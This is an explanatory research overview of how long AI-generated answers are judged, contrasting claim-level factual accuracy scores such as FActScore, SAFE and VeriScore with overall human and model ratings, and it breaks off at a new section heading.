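# Factual accuracy and overall quality in judging long AI-generated text

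## Two ways to judge a long answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer a question with several paragraphs, such as a biography, a medical explanation or a report with references. Researchers judge such text by two main standards, factual accuracy and overall quality. To judge accuracy, they split the answer into single statements and check each one against Wikipedia, a web search or another source. To judge overall quality, a person or a second language model reads the whole answer and rates it, or picks the better of two answers. Developers use both kinds of judgement to rank and train models, so it matters whether the two agree.

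This problem hardly arises with short answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test in which every question has one reference answer. One question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. A grading model marks a reply correct if it names Wout Weghorst, incorrect if it names somebody else, and not attempted if it declines to answer. The researchers read 300 graded replies by hand and disagreed with the grader on two.

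A single right-or-wrong mark does not suit a biography. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for biographies of 183 people and had annotators break the replies into single pieces of information. The average reply contained about 35 pieces, with four or five in each sentence, and two sentences in five mixed information that Wikipedia supported with information that it did not. A strict right-or-wrong mark would give zero both to a reply that is two thirds right and to one that is a tenth right. Accuracy on short questions is also not a safe guide to accuracy in long answers, because errors became more common towards the end of the text in all three systems that the team tested.

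An answer can also fail without containing any errors. Min and colleagues give a short biography of Mary I of England in which each statement is accurate, but it never explains how she got back into the line of succession and became queen.

### Counting claims

A claim is one checkable statement that a person, or more often a model, extracts from a longer answer. Min and colleagues call this an "atomic fact". Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, extract only "verifiable claims", which each describe a single event or state, and leave out advice, opinion and fiction. A human or automatic checker then compares each claim with the chosen evidence. A claim is supported if the evidence backs it and unsupported otherwise.

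Write T for the number of claims in an answer and S for the number of supported ones. The usual scores need only these two counts and a target number K. In the notation of Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, slightly simplified, they are:

- Factual precision: P = S / T
- Recall at K: R = min(S / K, 1)
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

The count S can also be used as a score by itself. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) call it the detail level in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They distinguish it from length because a model can make an answer longer by adding false statements.

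Factual precision gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong birth year lowers the score as much as a wrong middle name. It also ignores omissions. As Chen and colleagues point out, an answer with one safe fact and an answer with fifty correct facts both score 1.0, and the first is far easier to produce. Min and colleagues average precision only over the requests that a model answers, which leaves out refusals, so they recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of claims next to it.

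Wei and colleagues proposed F1@K in 2024 to reward answers that are accurate and contain enough supported claims. It is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), an average that stays near the lower of the two, so a high score requires both. Once an answer has K supported claims, R stays at 1 and the formula becomes 2P / (1 + P), which depends only on precision.

The name "recall" overstates what R measures. Nobody has a list of the facts a good answer should contain, so R measures only whether the answer has enough supported claims, whatever they are. A biography of Mary I could reach full recall without mentioning that she became queen. The choice of K also varies between papers. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims across all the models' answers in a domain. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, fix it at 20 for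 biographies. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, use 100, and the recall formula they print counts all claims towards the target, supported or not. F1@K scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if K and the formula match.

### True, supported and cited

All of these scores measure whether some source supports a claim, rather than measuring truth directly. Researchers often fail to distinguish whether a claim is true, whether a chosen body of evidence supports it, and whether the source cited beside it supports it. Any one of these can hold without the others.

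Min and colleagues state that they check whether a given source supports a claim, and that they leave the choice of a trustworthy source to the user. One claim in their work is that the actor Kang Ji-hwan has given money to charities. Annotators marked it unsupported because his Wikipedia page doesn't mention such gifts, though he may well have made them. The source can also be wrong, and then a false claim counts as supported.

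Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims from model answers with web search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42% or so. The team then merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" class, as most automatic checkers do. Only about one in sixteen claims in that class had evidence against it, so a factual precision of 0.55 does not mean that 45% of an answer is false. The share of supported claims also depends on which evidence is used. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked web-supported biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article, the article supported only two fifths of them.

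Whether a cited source supports a statement is a narrower question. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test this by asking whether an ordinary listener would agree to the sentence "According to P, s", where s is the statement and P is the passage the system offers for it. Their example is the statement that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The passage gives his date of birth and the month of release but not his age. The statement still passes because the listener can work out his age from those dates. Rashkin and colleagues explicitly do not judge whether the statement is true, and they treat the quality of the source as a separate measurement.

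*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two scores for answers with references. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Both are necessary because a system that cited every available page after every sentence would have high citation recall but very low citation precision. Despite its name, citation recall is the closer of the two to factual precision, which is also a share of statements.

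A citation to a real document is weak evidence for a claim by itself. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of open biomedical research questions, includes an audit of 4,649 citations whose identifiers led to real publications. The cited work supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in the other 15.9%. Min and colleagues (2023) tested one search-based system, which gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

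The literature uses terms loosely enough to cause confusion. *Nomad* (2026), which describes a system that explores data and writes reports, uses "factuality" to mean that the cited source supports the claim. Its example of a failure is a sentence that says revenue grew 15% but cites a page that gives 15% as the growth in the number of users. That is a citation error, and the revenue figure might still be right.

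### Rating the whole answer

An overall rating is a single judgement of a whole answer, such as a score. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked paid online workers to rate summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria the workers found important. Other studies set the criterion for the raters. Liu and colleagues, for example, asked raters to say on a five-point scale how much they agreed that an answer was "helpful and informative".

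The judgment can also be a choice between two answers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user types any question and reads replies from two unnamed models. The user then votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose votes over scores because they saw no way to get a large crowd of strangers to grade by the same standard. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 people.

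The simplest summary of such votes is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one system's answer. Analysts must decide how to count votes that name no winner; *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), for instance, drops "both bad" votes and counts a tie as half a win for each side. A win rate also depends on the opponents, so a system that has met only weak ones looks better than it is. Leaderboards therefore often use a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system m a coefficient ξ(m) and sets the probability that m beats n at 1 / (1 + e^(ξ(n) − ξ(m))). The coefficients that best fit the votes are the systems' scores. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang fit this model as a logistic regression with extra terms for features such as the difference in length between the two answers. Each feature's coefficient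 shows how strongly that feature is associated with winning.

The overall rating can also come from a model judge, a language model that researchers prompt or train for this task. Huang and Chen had GPT-4 score answers from 1 to 10. Chen and colleagues had a model compare each new answer with one from the system before training, and they took a win rate above 50% as a sign that training had not made the answers less helpful.

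A single overall score, whoever gives it, combines judgments about whether the answer is relevant, complete, clear, well organized and correct. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) paid experts in seven fields to choose between pairs of answers and explain their choices in writing. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on a question and still often disagreed. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the experts weighing the same qualities differently, rather than to carelessness, and a verdict of "better" doesn't show those weights. They recommend rating each quality separately instead of giving one overall score.

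### Three answers to one question

An invented example shows how much the two judgements can differ. Three systems each write a biography of a minor painter, and K is 20. Answer A is brief and cautious, with 10 claims, all supported. Answer B is detailed and well written, with 40 claims, 28 of them supported. Answer C makes 25 claims, 24 of them supported, but 15 are about the painting of the period rather than the painter. A group of raters reads all three answers, and their average ratings are on a scale from 0 to 1.

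| Answer | Claims | Supported (detail level) | Factual precision | F1@20 | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | **1.00** | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| B | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.82 | **0.9** |
| C | 25 | 24 | 0.96 | **0.98** | 0.5 |

A has the highest factual precision, C has the highest F1@20, and the raters prefer B. A's recall is 10/20, so its F1@20 is 2 × 1.0 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67. B and C both pass the target of 20, so their F1@20 scores differ only because of precision. B has the lowest precision of the three, and the raters like C least.

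The winner depends as much on K as on the texts. With K at 10, A has full recall and wins with a perfect score of 1.0. With K at 100, the value Huang and Chen use, B wins with 0.40 to C's 0.38.

C leads because it is padded with claims that aren't about the painter. If its one unsupported claim is about the painter and a checker removes the 15 claims that aren't, C has 9 supported claims out of 10, and its F1@20 drops from 0.98 to 0.60. If everything in A and B is on topic, the order becomes B, A, C, which matches the raters' order. That match is a product of the invented numbers, but it suggests that some apparent disagreements between claim scores and readers' judgments are about relevance and have little to do with truth.

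Real models have given answers like A and C. Amatya and colleagues compared five training methods and the untrained model on biographies. The method with the highest precision, 0.37, averaged 0.4 supported claims per answer and had the lowest F1@20, about 0.04. As for C, Chen and colleagues asked a model in training who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

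To find out whether readers really favour answers like B, with its 12 unsupported claims, we need studies that collect both judgements on the same answers, not an invented table. Such studies should first establish how closely the two judgements agree, which may depend on what is being compared. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found experts' overall preferences useful for comparing whole systems but poorly suited to judging single answers or single qualities. The experts agreed with one another only 55.0% of the time, which limits how well any claim score could predict their preferences.

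The two judgements miss different errors, which matters when they disagree. Claim scores don't catch irrelevant or missing material, and readers may accept a confident falsehood they can't check. The judgements can also differ over something other than accuracy. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes a team's entries in a shared test of systems that search and then write. On 13 of 17 topics, assessors preferred the system that covered fewer of the required points, and neither length nor readability explained the preference. In a second batch the preference was reversed, but the difference was not statistically significant.

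Cost is a practical reason to ask whether one judgement can replace the other. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have a single biography checked by hand, whereas Chatbot Arena collects votes for free from users who wanted an answer anyway. If votes provided the same information, few people would pay for the checking.

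## How claim checks work and how far their scores can be trusted

Because paying people to check every claim is expensive, researchers now leave most of the work to language models. Nearly all automatic checkers follow the same steps, which a sentence about Michelangelo can illustrate. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) includes the sentence in a prompt to show a model what a checkable claim looks like. According to the sentence, Michelangelo agreed in 1504 to paint a huge fresco for Florence's city hall, to pair with one that Leonardo da Vinci had just begun.

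1. A model extracts the claims. The prompt lists two for this sentence: Michelangelo agreed to paint the fresco in 1504, and Leonardo began a mural for the same building at about that time.
2. The model words each claim so that a reader can understand it without the rest of the answer. "He" becomes "Michelangelo", and "another" becomes a mural for the Florence city hall.
3. The checker looks for evidence, for example by sending the claim to Google as a search query and collecting up to ten results.
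4. A model compares the claim with the evidence and labels it. In most checkers every detail has to be right, so if the results confirm the fresco but not the year, the whole claim is unsupported.
5. The checker adds up the labels. If the evidence backs only the claim about Leonardo, this sentence adds two to the answer's total of claims, T, and one to its supported claims, S.

Neither of the two claims mentions that the paintings were meant as a pair, so the score would be the same even if that part of the sentence were false.

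### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Later claim checks followed the method of FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023), which checks biographies against Wikipedia. People did the checking at first. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, proposed a list of the claims in each biography, and annotators corrected it. Other annotators then marked each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. When two people labelled the same text, they agreed on 96% of the claims in InstructGPT's biographies, 90% in ChatGPT's and 88% in those by Perplexity, a search-based system. Factual precision, the share of all claims marked as supported, was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity. An irrelevant claim lowered it as much as an unsupported one.

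The automatic version of FActScore fetches passages from Wikipedia and asks a model whether the claim is true or false. It has no separate test of relevance. Min and colleagues report an error rate of under 2%, but this is the gap between the automatic and human scores for a whole system, using whichever variant of the checker suits that system best, rather than the share of claims it labels wrongly. Wrong labels in opposite directions cancel out. Labelling InstructGPT's claims at random would have put its score only 7.5 points off, because Wikipedia supported a little under half of them, while one variant that did consult Wikipedia was 14.1 points off. As the checker, ChatGPT labelled single claims more accurately than a smaller model combined with a second test, yet its overall scores were further off for two of the three systems, because most of its mistakes were unsupported claims that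 it accepted, which raised the score instead of cancelling out.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues published in 2024 together with F1@K, extended the method beyond biographies. It replaces Wikipedia with Google Search and adds two steps after extraction, one to clarify vague references and one to drop claims irrelevant to the question. Song and colleagues criticized the extraction, which reuses FActScore's prompt almost unchanged and often splits text too finely. From a description of Longwood House, SAFE produced separate claims that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. The relevance step also discarded claims that a checker could have verified. Song and colleagues point out that the evaluation of SAFE's agreement with people used only FActScore's biographies, so it is weak evidence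 of agreement on the many other topics SAFE was built to cover.

VeriScore extracts only claims that a search could plausibly confirm. It reads each sentence together with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can resolve pronouns without a separate rewriting step. The number of claims it finds depends heavily on the kind of text. It found 2.31 claims per sentence when GPT-4 continued passages from non-fiction books and 0.03 when GPT-4 wrote stories. Three raters preferred VeriScore's claim lists to SAFE's 93% of the time, but the comparison somewhat favored VeriScore. The raters were told to choose the list with less uncheckable content, which VeriScore was designed to leave out, and the VeriScore team ran SAFE without its relevance step to save time and money.

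The evidence on labelling is stronger. Three annotators labelled the same 50 claims using the search results, and all three agreed on 82% of them. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73. The best open model that the team trained as a checker reached an F1 of 0.84 against the human labels. People can therefore decide fairly consistently whether search results support a claim, and models come reasonably close to matching them, but this is a narrower task than deciding whether the claim is true.

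### Faster checkers and the size of a claim

VeriScore is slow. Rajendhran and colleagues found that checking a typical response, which has 14 sentences and 23 claims, takes about 60 calls to models and search engines and about 100 seconds. They trained a small model on VeriScore's output to read the whole response with its search results and write out the labelled claims in one pass. This model, VeriFastScore, is 6.6 times faster. Its scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80 for single responses and 0.94 for system averages.

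VeriFastScore and VeriScore agree less closely on individual claims. VeriFastScore reproduced about 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same label, gave 18% the opposite label and missed 15%. Since VeriScore also makes mistakes, the first author checked 401 of VeriFastScore's claims by hand and found 8.5% of the labels wrong. Three quarters of these errors favoured the answer. VeriFastScore also missed claims in 29% of the responses, and in half of those it extracted claims only from the last few sentences.

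*FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also aims for speed, extracting claims from larger chunks of text and adding a first check based on the model's confidence. It collects whole web pages as evidence, while VeriScore uses only the short snippets on a results page. On its annotated benchmark, FaStfact agreed with human evaluation more closely than the earlier checkers did. There was good reason to expect longer documents to help, since Song and colleagues had examined 40 claims that VeriScore rejected and found none directly contradicted. One was that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. No snippet mentioned both the era and stuffed tigers, and the team's own longer search did not settle the matter either.

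Two checkers from August 2026 take opposite approaches to how large a claim should be. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses smaller pieces, splitting a claim into a core statement and its qualifiers, such as a date or a condition, and counting each as one unit. The paper's example is a short text stating that France is in Europe and, as of 2026, has 64.5 million people excluding the overseas departments. If only the year is wrong, VeriScore rejects the second of the two claims it extracts, for a precision of 0.50. TriQua counts two core statements and two qualifiers and rejects only the year, for a precision of 0.75. Both scores are correct, but they divide the same error by different totals.

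Liu and colleagues tested TriQua on 157 of the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues' annotators had labelled. With the largest Qwen model as the checker, TriQua's scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the human scores and an average error of 0.082, compared with 0.88 and 0.090 for VeriScore. This improvement is small and matters less here than the remaining error. Even on plain biographies and with access to Wikipedia, a recent checker's score for a single answer differs from the human score by about eight points on average.

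*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) argues that splitting text creates errors, because the pieces can lose context or change meaning. Its method keeps each sentence whole and maps which people, places and things the sentence connects. If everything is connected and no two items are more than three links apart, a model checks the sentence all at once. Otherwise, it checks the links one by one and searches again for any that remain undecided. This method had the best average results across five groups of underlying models, on 5,020 labelled sentences derived from FaStfact's benchmark and on two specialist test sets.

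However, one refuted link is enough to refute the whole sentence, so a sentence with one slip counts the same as one that is wrong throughout. Min and colleagues had split sentences into smaller claims to avoid this and allow partial credit. But splitting can lose meaning that whole sentences preserve, and no checker so far has avoided this trade-off.

### The same answers with different scores

An accuracy score depends on how an answer is checked as well as on the answer itself. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues tested how much scores change when researchers repeat a check or make another reasonable choice about how to run it. They used answers from one model in its original form and after five kinds of accuracy training. Several of the checking choices changed the scores more than any of the training methods did.

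The problems start with extraction. When the checker ran twice on the same responses, it returned identical claim lists for fewer than half of them. Some differences may be only in wording, and others will average out over hundreds of answers, but for a single answer both S and T are uncertain. The lists also contain odd entries. In a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, VeriScore extracted bare song titles as claims and labelled them supported. In one of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, it counted the statement that she was a community leader twice, once with a grammatical mistake. Two of the researchers read a sample of 300 extracted claims and agreed that 24 were not claims.

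Irrelevant claims made a larger difference. The table shows factual precision under VeriScore's ordinary labels, and then after Amatya and colleagues stopped crediting claims that a model judged irrelevant to the request. It includes four of the five training methods (FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL and FactGRPO) and omits the fifth because that method mostly produces answers of a few words.

| System | Biographies, all claims | Biographies, relevant only | General instructions, all claims | General instructions, relevant only |
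|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.618 | 0.491 |
| FLAME | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.621 | 0.500 |
| FactAlign | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.598 | 0.484 |
| KnowRL | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.582 | 0.471 |
| FactGRPO | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.624 | 0.471 |

The relevance filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general instructions. FactGRPO went from the highest precision on general instructions to a tie for the lowest, but the differences between these systems were not statistically significant even before filtering. The true effect of relevance is probably smaller than the table suggests, because where the two human auditors agreed with each other, they upheld 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

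The choice of evidence mattered even more. When Amatya and colleagues replaced web search with the subject's own Wikipedia article, the untrained model's precision on biographies fell from 0.351 to 0.140, and more than a quarter of its claims changed label. The other systems that write long answers also lost about 20 points. FLAME and FactGRPO, which had ranked below the untrained model, now ranked above it.

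Huang and Chen had earlier concluded that replacing Google with a Wikipedia search in SAFE made very little difference. The new counts correlated with the old ones at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. This result and the less reassuring one from Amatya and colleagues can both be right, because Huang and Chen searched all of Wikipedia, whereas Amatya and colleagues used a single article per person. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the counts rose or fell overall. If every answer lost half its supported claims, the old and new counts would still correlate perfectly.

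When K is the median number of claims across the models being compared, a system's F1@K also depends on which other models are included. Amatya and colleagues computed K from several pools of models and applied each value to the same biographies. The untrained model scored 0.442 with K at 5 and 0.331 with K at 29. Adding a single training run to one pool raised K from 20 to 23, which erased an otherwise significant improvement by FactGRPO.

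Results from the original SAFE study, summarized in *HalluLens* (2025), show the same sensitivity on a larger scale. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 out of 100 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of any model, 92.8, but an F1@64 of 73.5. Answer length explains much of this kind of gap. In Song and colleagues' tests, one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote about 16 sentences per answer and averaged 56.0, while a newer version wrote about nine and averaged 43.5. A reader who wanted a short answer might well have preferred the newer version.

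Even the way a study scores answers with no claims can decide its result. VeriScore found no claims in most of the very short answers from the fifth training method, and Amatya and colleagues gave those answers a precision of zero. Leaving them out raised the method's precision on general instructions from 0.101 to 0.781. Scores also depend on the test questions. When the researchers used a new version of a standard question set, generated in 2026 with its makers' procedure, an unchanged model's absolute scores moved by about 19 points. A published accuracy score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the exact questions and settings used.

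The checkers make different kinds of errors, so no single correction would work for all of them. VeriScore seems too strict. On the claims where the two auditors agreed, they confirmed 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. As a rough illustration, if both rates held everywhere, a measured precision of 0.35 would correspond to a corrected one of 0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.57. The real correction could be quite different, because the audit sample had an artificial balance of labels and the calculation leaves out every claim on which the auditors disagreed. VeriFastScore and the ChatGPT version of FActScore mostly erred by accepting too many claims.

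### What a perfect check would still miss

Even if every claim list were complete and every label correct, factual precision would depend only on two counts, S and T. Much of what makes an answer accurate or misleading affects neither count.

Omissions, like the gap in the short biography of Mary I, are the clearest case, and F1@K does not detect them either. Its recall term only compares the number of supported claims with a target, which some of the terminology obscures. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the underlying model, calls this term "helpfulness".

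FActScore gives every claim equal weight, which Min and colleagues state as an assumption. This may be tolerable for biographies, but it is less so for advice. If an answer about a medicine makes ten claims and nine are correct, its precision is 0.9 whether the mistake is the year of approval or the maximum dose. Some newer scores weight claims by importance or compare the answer with a reference list of facts. Both approaches require someone to decide what matters.

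An answer that fails completely can still earn a high score from off-topic claims. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, a reply that described the Shaolin Temple instead of a humorist called Shaolin scored 0.84 on a measure close to factual precision. FActScore's human annotators would have marked most of those claims as irrelevant, which would have lowered the score. FActScore's automated version dropped this relevance check. SAFE restored a form of it, but VeriScore left it out, partly because SAFE's check removed too many good claims.

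When a checker turns a text into a list of claims, it discards order and emphasis. Shuffling an answer's sentences or moving a crucial warning from the first line to the last doesn't change its precision, as long as the extracted claims stay the same. The order can also imply something that no single claim states. Suppose a report says that a charity's director resigned in May, then that £2 million was missing from its accounts. If the money vanished years before the director arrived, both claims are true, but the implied link between them is false. Min and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, warning that FActScore may not suit nuanced human writing that deceives by intention or implication.

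Links between facts are hard to check. Song and colleagues discuss the claim that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker can split this into the victory and the reputation and confirm both, but it then hasn't checked whether one led to the other. If it leaves the claim whole, it needs a source that makes the same connection, and a search snippet seldom does. Explanations consist largely of such links. Claims from GPT-4's answers to "explain like I'm five" questions averaged 12 words, compared with seven for FActScore's biography claims, and Song and colleagues expect long, complex claims to be judged inconclusive more often.

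### Why researchers still check single claims

Despite these faults, the main advantage of checking individual claims over making a single overall judgement of accuracy is that it locates the errors. A score of six out of ten doesn't show a writer what to correct, whereas a list of checked claims would include one with a wrong date, and TriQua would also mark the date as the faulty part. Readers can also look up a rejected claim and find that the checker was wrong, which is how Amatya and colleagues learned that VeriScore is too strict.

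*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for splitting answers into claims. Its methods use no outside evidence. A model answers the same question several times, and a statement is treated as doubtful if the other answers don't back it up. Scoring separate claims generally gave better results than scoring whole sentences, and using those scores to filter out doubtful claims made long answers more accurate. The study did not use the search and labelling steps, so it is not evidence that those steps work.

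At least one attempt to score accuracy without first listing an answer's claims has worked badly. Rajendhran and colleagues trained a version of their checker to predict the accuracy score directly from the answer and the evidence. They abandoned it after it reached 75% accuracy on its training data but 45% on new data.

Another advantage of claim checks is that human annotators tend to agree on the labels. In the FActScore study, pairs of annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of them. Agreement was lower in Amatya and colleagues' audit, at 78% with a kappa of 0.50, on a sample that deliberately included many rejected and irrelevant claims. Even that is well above the 55% agreement among experts who compared whole research reports. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but people find it easier to agree on whether a page confirms a date than on which of two reports is better.

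Averages over many answers are also more dependable than scores for single ones. Min and colleagues ranked twelve models and a set of human-written biographies with two quite different automatic checkers, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.99. Those models ranged from very poor to fairly good. Amatya and colleagues compared systems that scored within a few points of each other, and the choice of evidence was enough to change their order. Claim scores are therefore useful for distinguishing a careless system from a careful one, but less reliable for comparing two similar systems or two similar answers.

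This affects any study that compares claim scores with ratings. Suppose readers prefer an answer with a factual precision of 0.70 to one with 0.78. The preferred answer may still be the more accurate one, so the preference doesn't show that good writing distracted readers from the errors. A good checker's average error on a single biography is at least as large as this eight-point difference, and on general instructions, ignoring irrelevant claims changes the score by more than that.

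A large enough study would reduce random error of this sort, but not a bias that depends on the style of the answer. An answer that explains why something happened contains more of the long, connected claims that search results rarely confirm, so a checker will tend to give it a lower score. Readers may like the same answer for its explanation. Ratings and claim scores would then diverge across thousands of answers, even if the explanatory ones contained no more falsehoods than the rest. Researchers can rule this out only if they know which statements are false, either because people have checked them or because the researchers planted the errors.

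## How much factual errors count in human ratings

People have already rated very large numbers of language models' answers, and several research teams have analyzed these ratings statistically to find which properties of an answer go with a high rating. This method is cheap, and it shows how people rate when nobody has pointed them towards the errors. But nobody controlled which answers contained errors or how else those answers differed from the rest, so a low weight for accuracy can have several causes.

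### Ten kinds of error

In 2023, Hosking and colleagues had workers rate the quality of 900 texts, written by four language models and by humans, on a 1-to-5 scale. Different workers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error: harmful content, faulty grammar or spelling, posing as a person or offering things a chatbot can't do, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong format or length, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresentation of the request, and self-contradiction.

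To link the two sets of judgements, the team fitted a Lasso regression, which predicts the quality score as

score ≈ b − (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀)

Each e is 1 if the text has that error and 0 if it doesn't, and each weight w is the number of points the error takes off the score. Lasso fits weights that predict the scores well while keeping the weights' total size small, and it sets a weight to zero if the error improves the prediction too little.

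Refusal had the largest weight. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request also lowered the score, but by much less. Four error types got no weight. These were the rarest, each in under 1% of texts, and Lasso shrinks the weights of rare errors more than those of common ones, so this doesn't show that raters tolerate harmful answers. Rarity can't explain why refusal outweighed factual error, because workers marked about 2% of texts as refusals and 6% as factually wrong.

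A more likely explanation is that factual errors are harder to spot than refusals, which are obvious at a glance. Workers who marked the same texts had an agreement score of 0.94 for refusals, where 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.64 for factual errors, the lowest of the ten error types. The instructions told workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but at the rate they were paid, they had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for each pair of texts, and the median worker made over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes to check two texts for ten kinds of error. The people who rated quality earned half as much per pair.

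The team's check for inattentive workers revealed another problem. Some pairs included a text that the same model had written for a different request. Such a text should lose marks for relevance, but it is no more likely than any other to contain false statements, and the team had told workers to judge facts regardless of the request. Workers noticed the swap and rated this text below the other over 97% of the time. But they also marked it down for factual errors and for contradicting itself, while their marks for repetition, refusal and format stayed about the same.

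Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers form an opinion of a text early on and then find errors to match it. Some of the mistaken marks may be more reasonable. If a description of one kettle appears under the specifications of another, a worker could fairly call its stated capacity false. In both cases, a mark for factual error partly reflects some other problem with the text. This would tend to inflate the weight of factual errors, because both groups of workers would react to that problem. Careless marking has the opposite effect, since random mistakes blur the difference between texts with errors and texts without them.

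Asking people to mark errors also changes how they rate quality. For almost every error type, the quality scores from workers who marked errors followed the marked errors more closely than the scores from people who only rated quality. The human-written texts had the highest rate of marked factual errors, at 8.3%. People who only rated quality ranked these texts third among the five sources, while those who had marked errors first ranked them last, though by only 0.01 points.

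A second round, in which the team also varied how confident the texts sounded, suggests how many errors workers miss. Excluding refusals, workers marked 4.3% of the texts written without any instruction about tone as factually wrong. When the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves, they found factual errors in 20.3%. They admit that they are not an unbiased panel, but their being stricter is unlikely to explain all of a nearly fivefold gap.

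If all the workers' marks were correct, they missed about four in five of the faulty texts. About 17% of the unmarked texts would then contain an error, so the regression would compare texts that are all faulty with texts of which one in six is faulty. It would understate the effect of an error on ratings by only about a sixth. Missed errors have a larger effect on the ratings themselves. The people who rated quality had less time and no reminder to check facts, so they probably missed at least as many errors, and they could not lower a rating for an error they hadn't noticed.

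### The reasons experts give

If raters overlook errors because checking takes time and knowledge, experts should respond to errors more strongly. A study by Xu and colleagues gives some support for this. Its 13 experts made 260 judgements on 140 pairs of answers, in fields from biology to law. About half of the pairs matched an answer from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with a popular answer from Reddit. The experts preferred GPT-3's answer 61.8% of the time on average, but the figure was 90% in economics and law and only 24.4% in history, where the human answers were by far the longest.

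The researchers then read 50 of the experts' written justifications and noted the qualities mentioned in each. They did the same with 50 justifications from crowdworkers who had compared answers by WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searches the web and cites what it finds. Experts mentioned factuality 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times. One expert, for example, objected to an answer about blood clots because it implied that blood thinners break clots down, which they don't.

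This comparison probably exaggerates how much more experts care about facts. The two groups judged different questions. Crowdworkers' justifications were optional and averaged 46 words, while experts' averaged 174. The experts' form also asked whether either answer contained factual errors or misconceptions, and told them to quote and explain any they found. These differences in length and instructions almost certainly led experts to mention facts more often. The experts' advantage may still be real, because crowdworkers generally judged facts by looking for support in the documents that WebGPT had retrieved, which covered only part of the answer.

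An expert can also mention an error and still choose the answer that contains it. Xu and colleagues found that ease of understanding most often decided the choice for both experts and crowdworkers. Completeness was a deciding factor in 12 of the experts' justifications and six of the crowdworkers'. On the baldness question, an expert preferred an answer that gave both hormonal and environmental causes to one that offered a single theory, but noted that both left out genetics.

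Two experts who judged the same pair agreed about 80% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa for the experts' choices ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Because the experts sometimes disagreed, even a perfect measure of accuracy could not have predicted every choice.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether automatic scores could predict which answer people preferred. One score, QAFactEval, measures how well an answer agrees with the documents the system retrieved. In 149 WebGPT pairs where crowdworkers had said which answer was more factual, that answer had the higher score 69% of the time. The answer crowdworkers preferred overall had the higher score in 50% of pairs with one human answer and 54% of pairs with two model answers. The score therefore contained some information about factual support but was almost useless for predicting the overall choice. Choosing the longer answer matched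 the experts' judgements 68% of the time.

### A weight of 0.052

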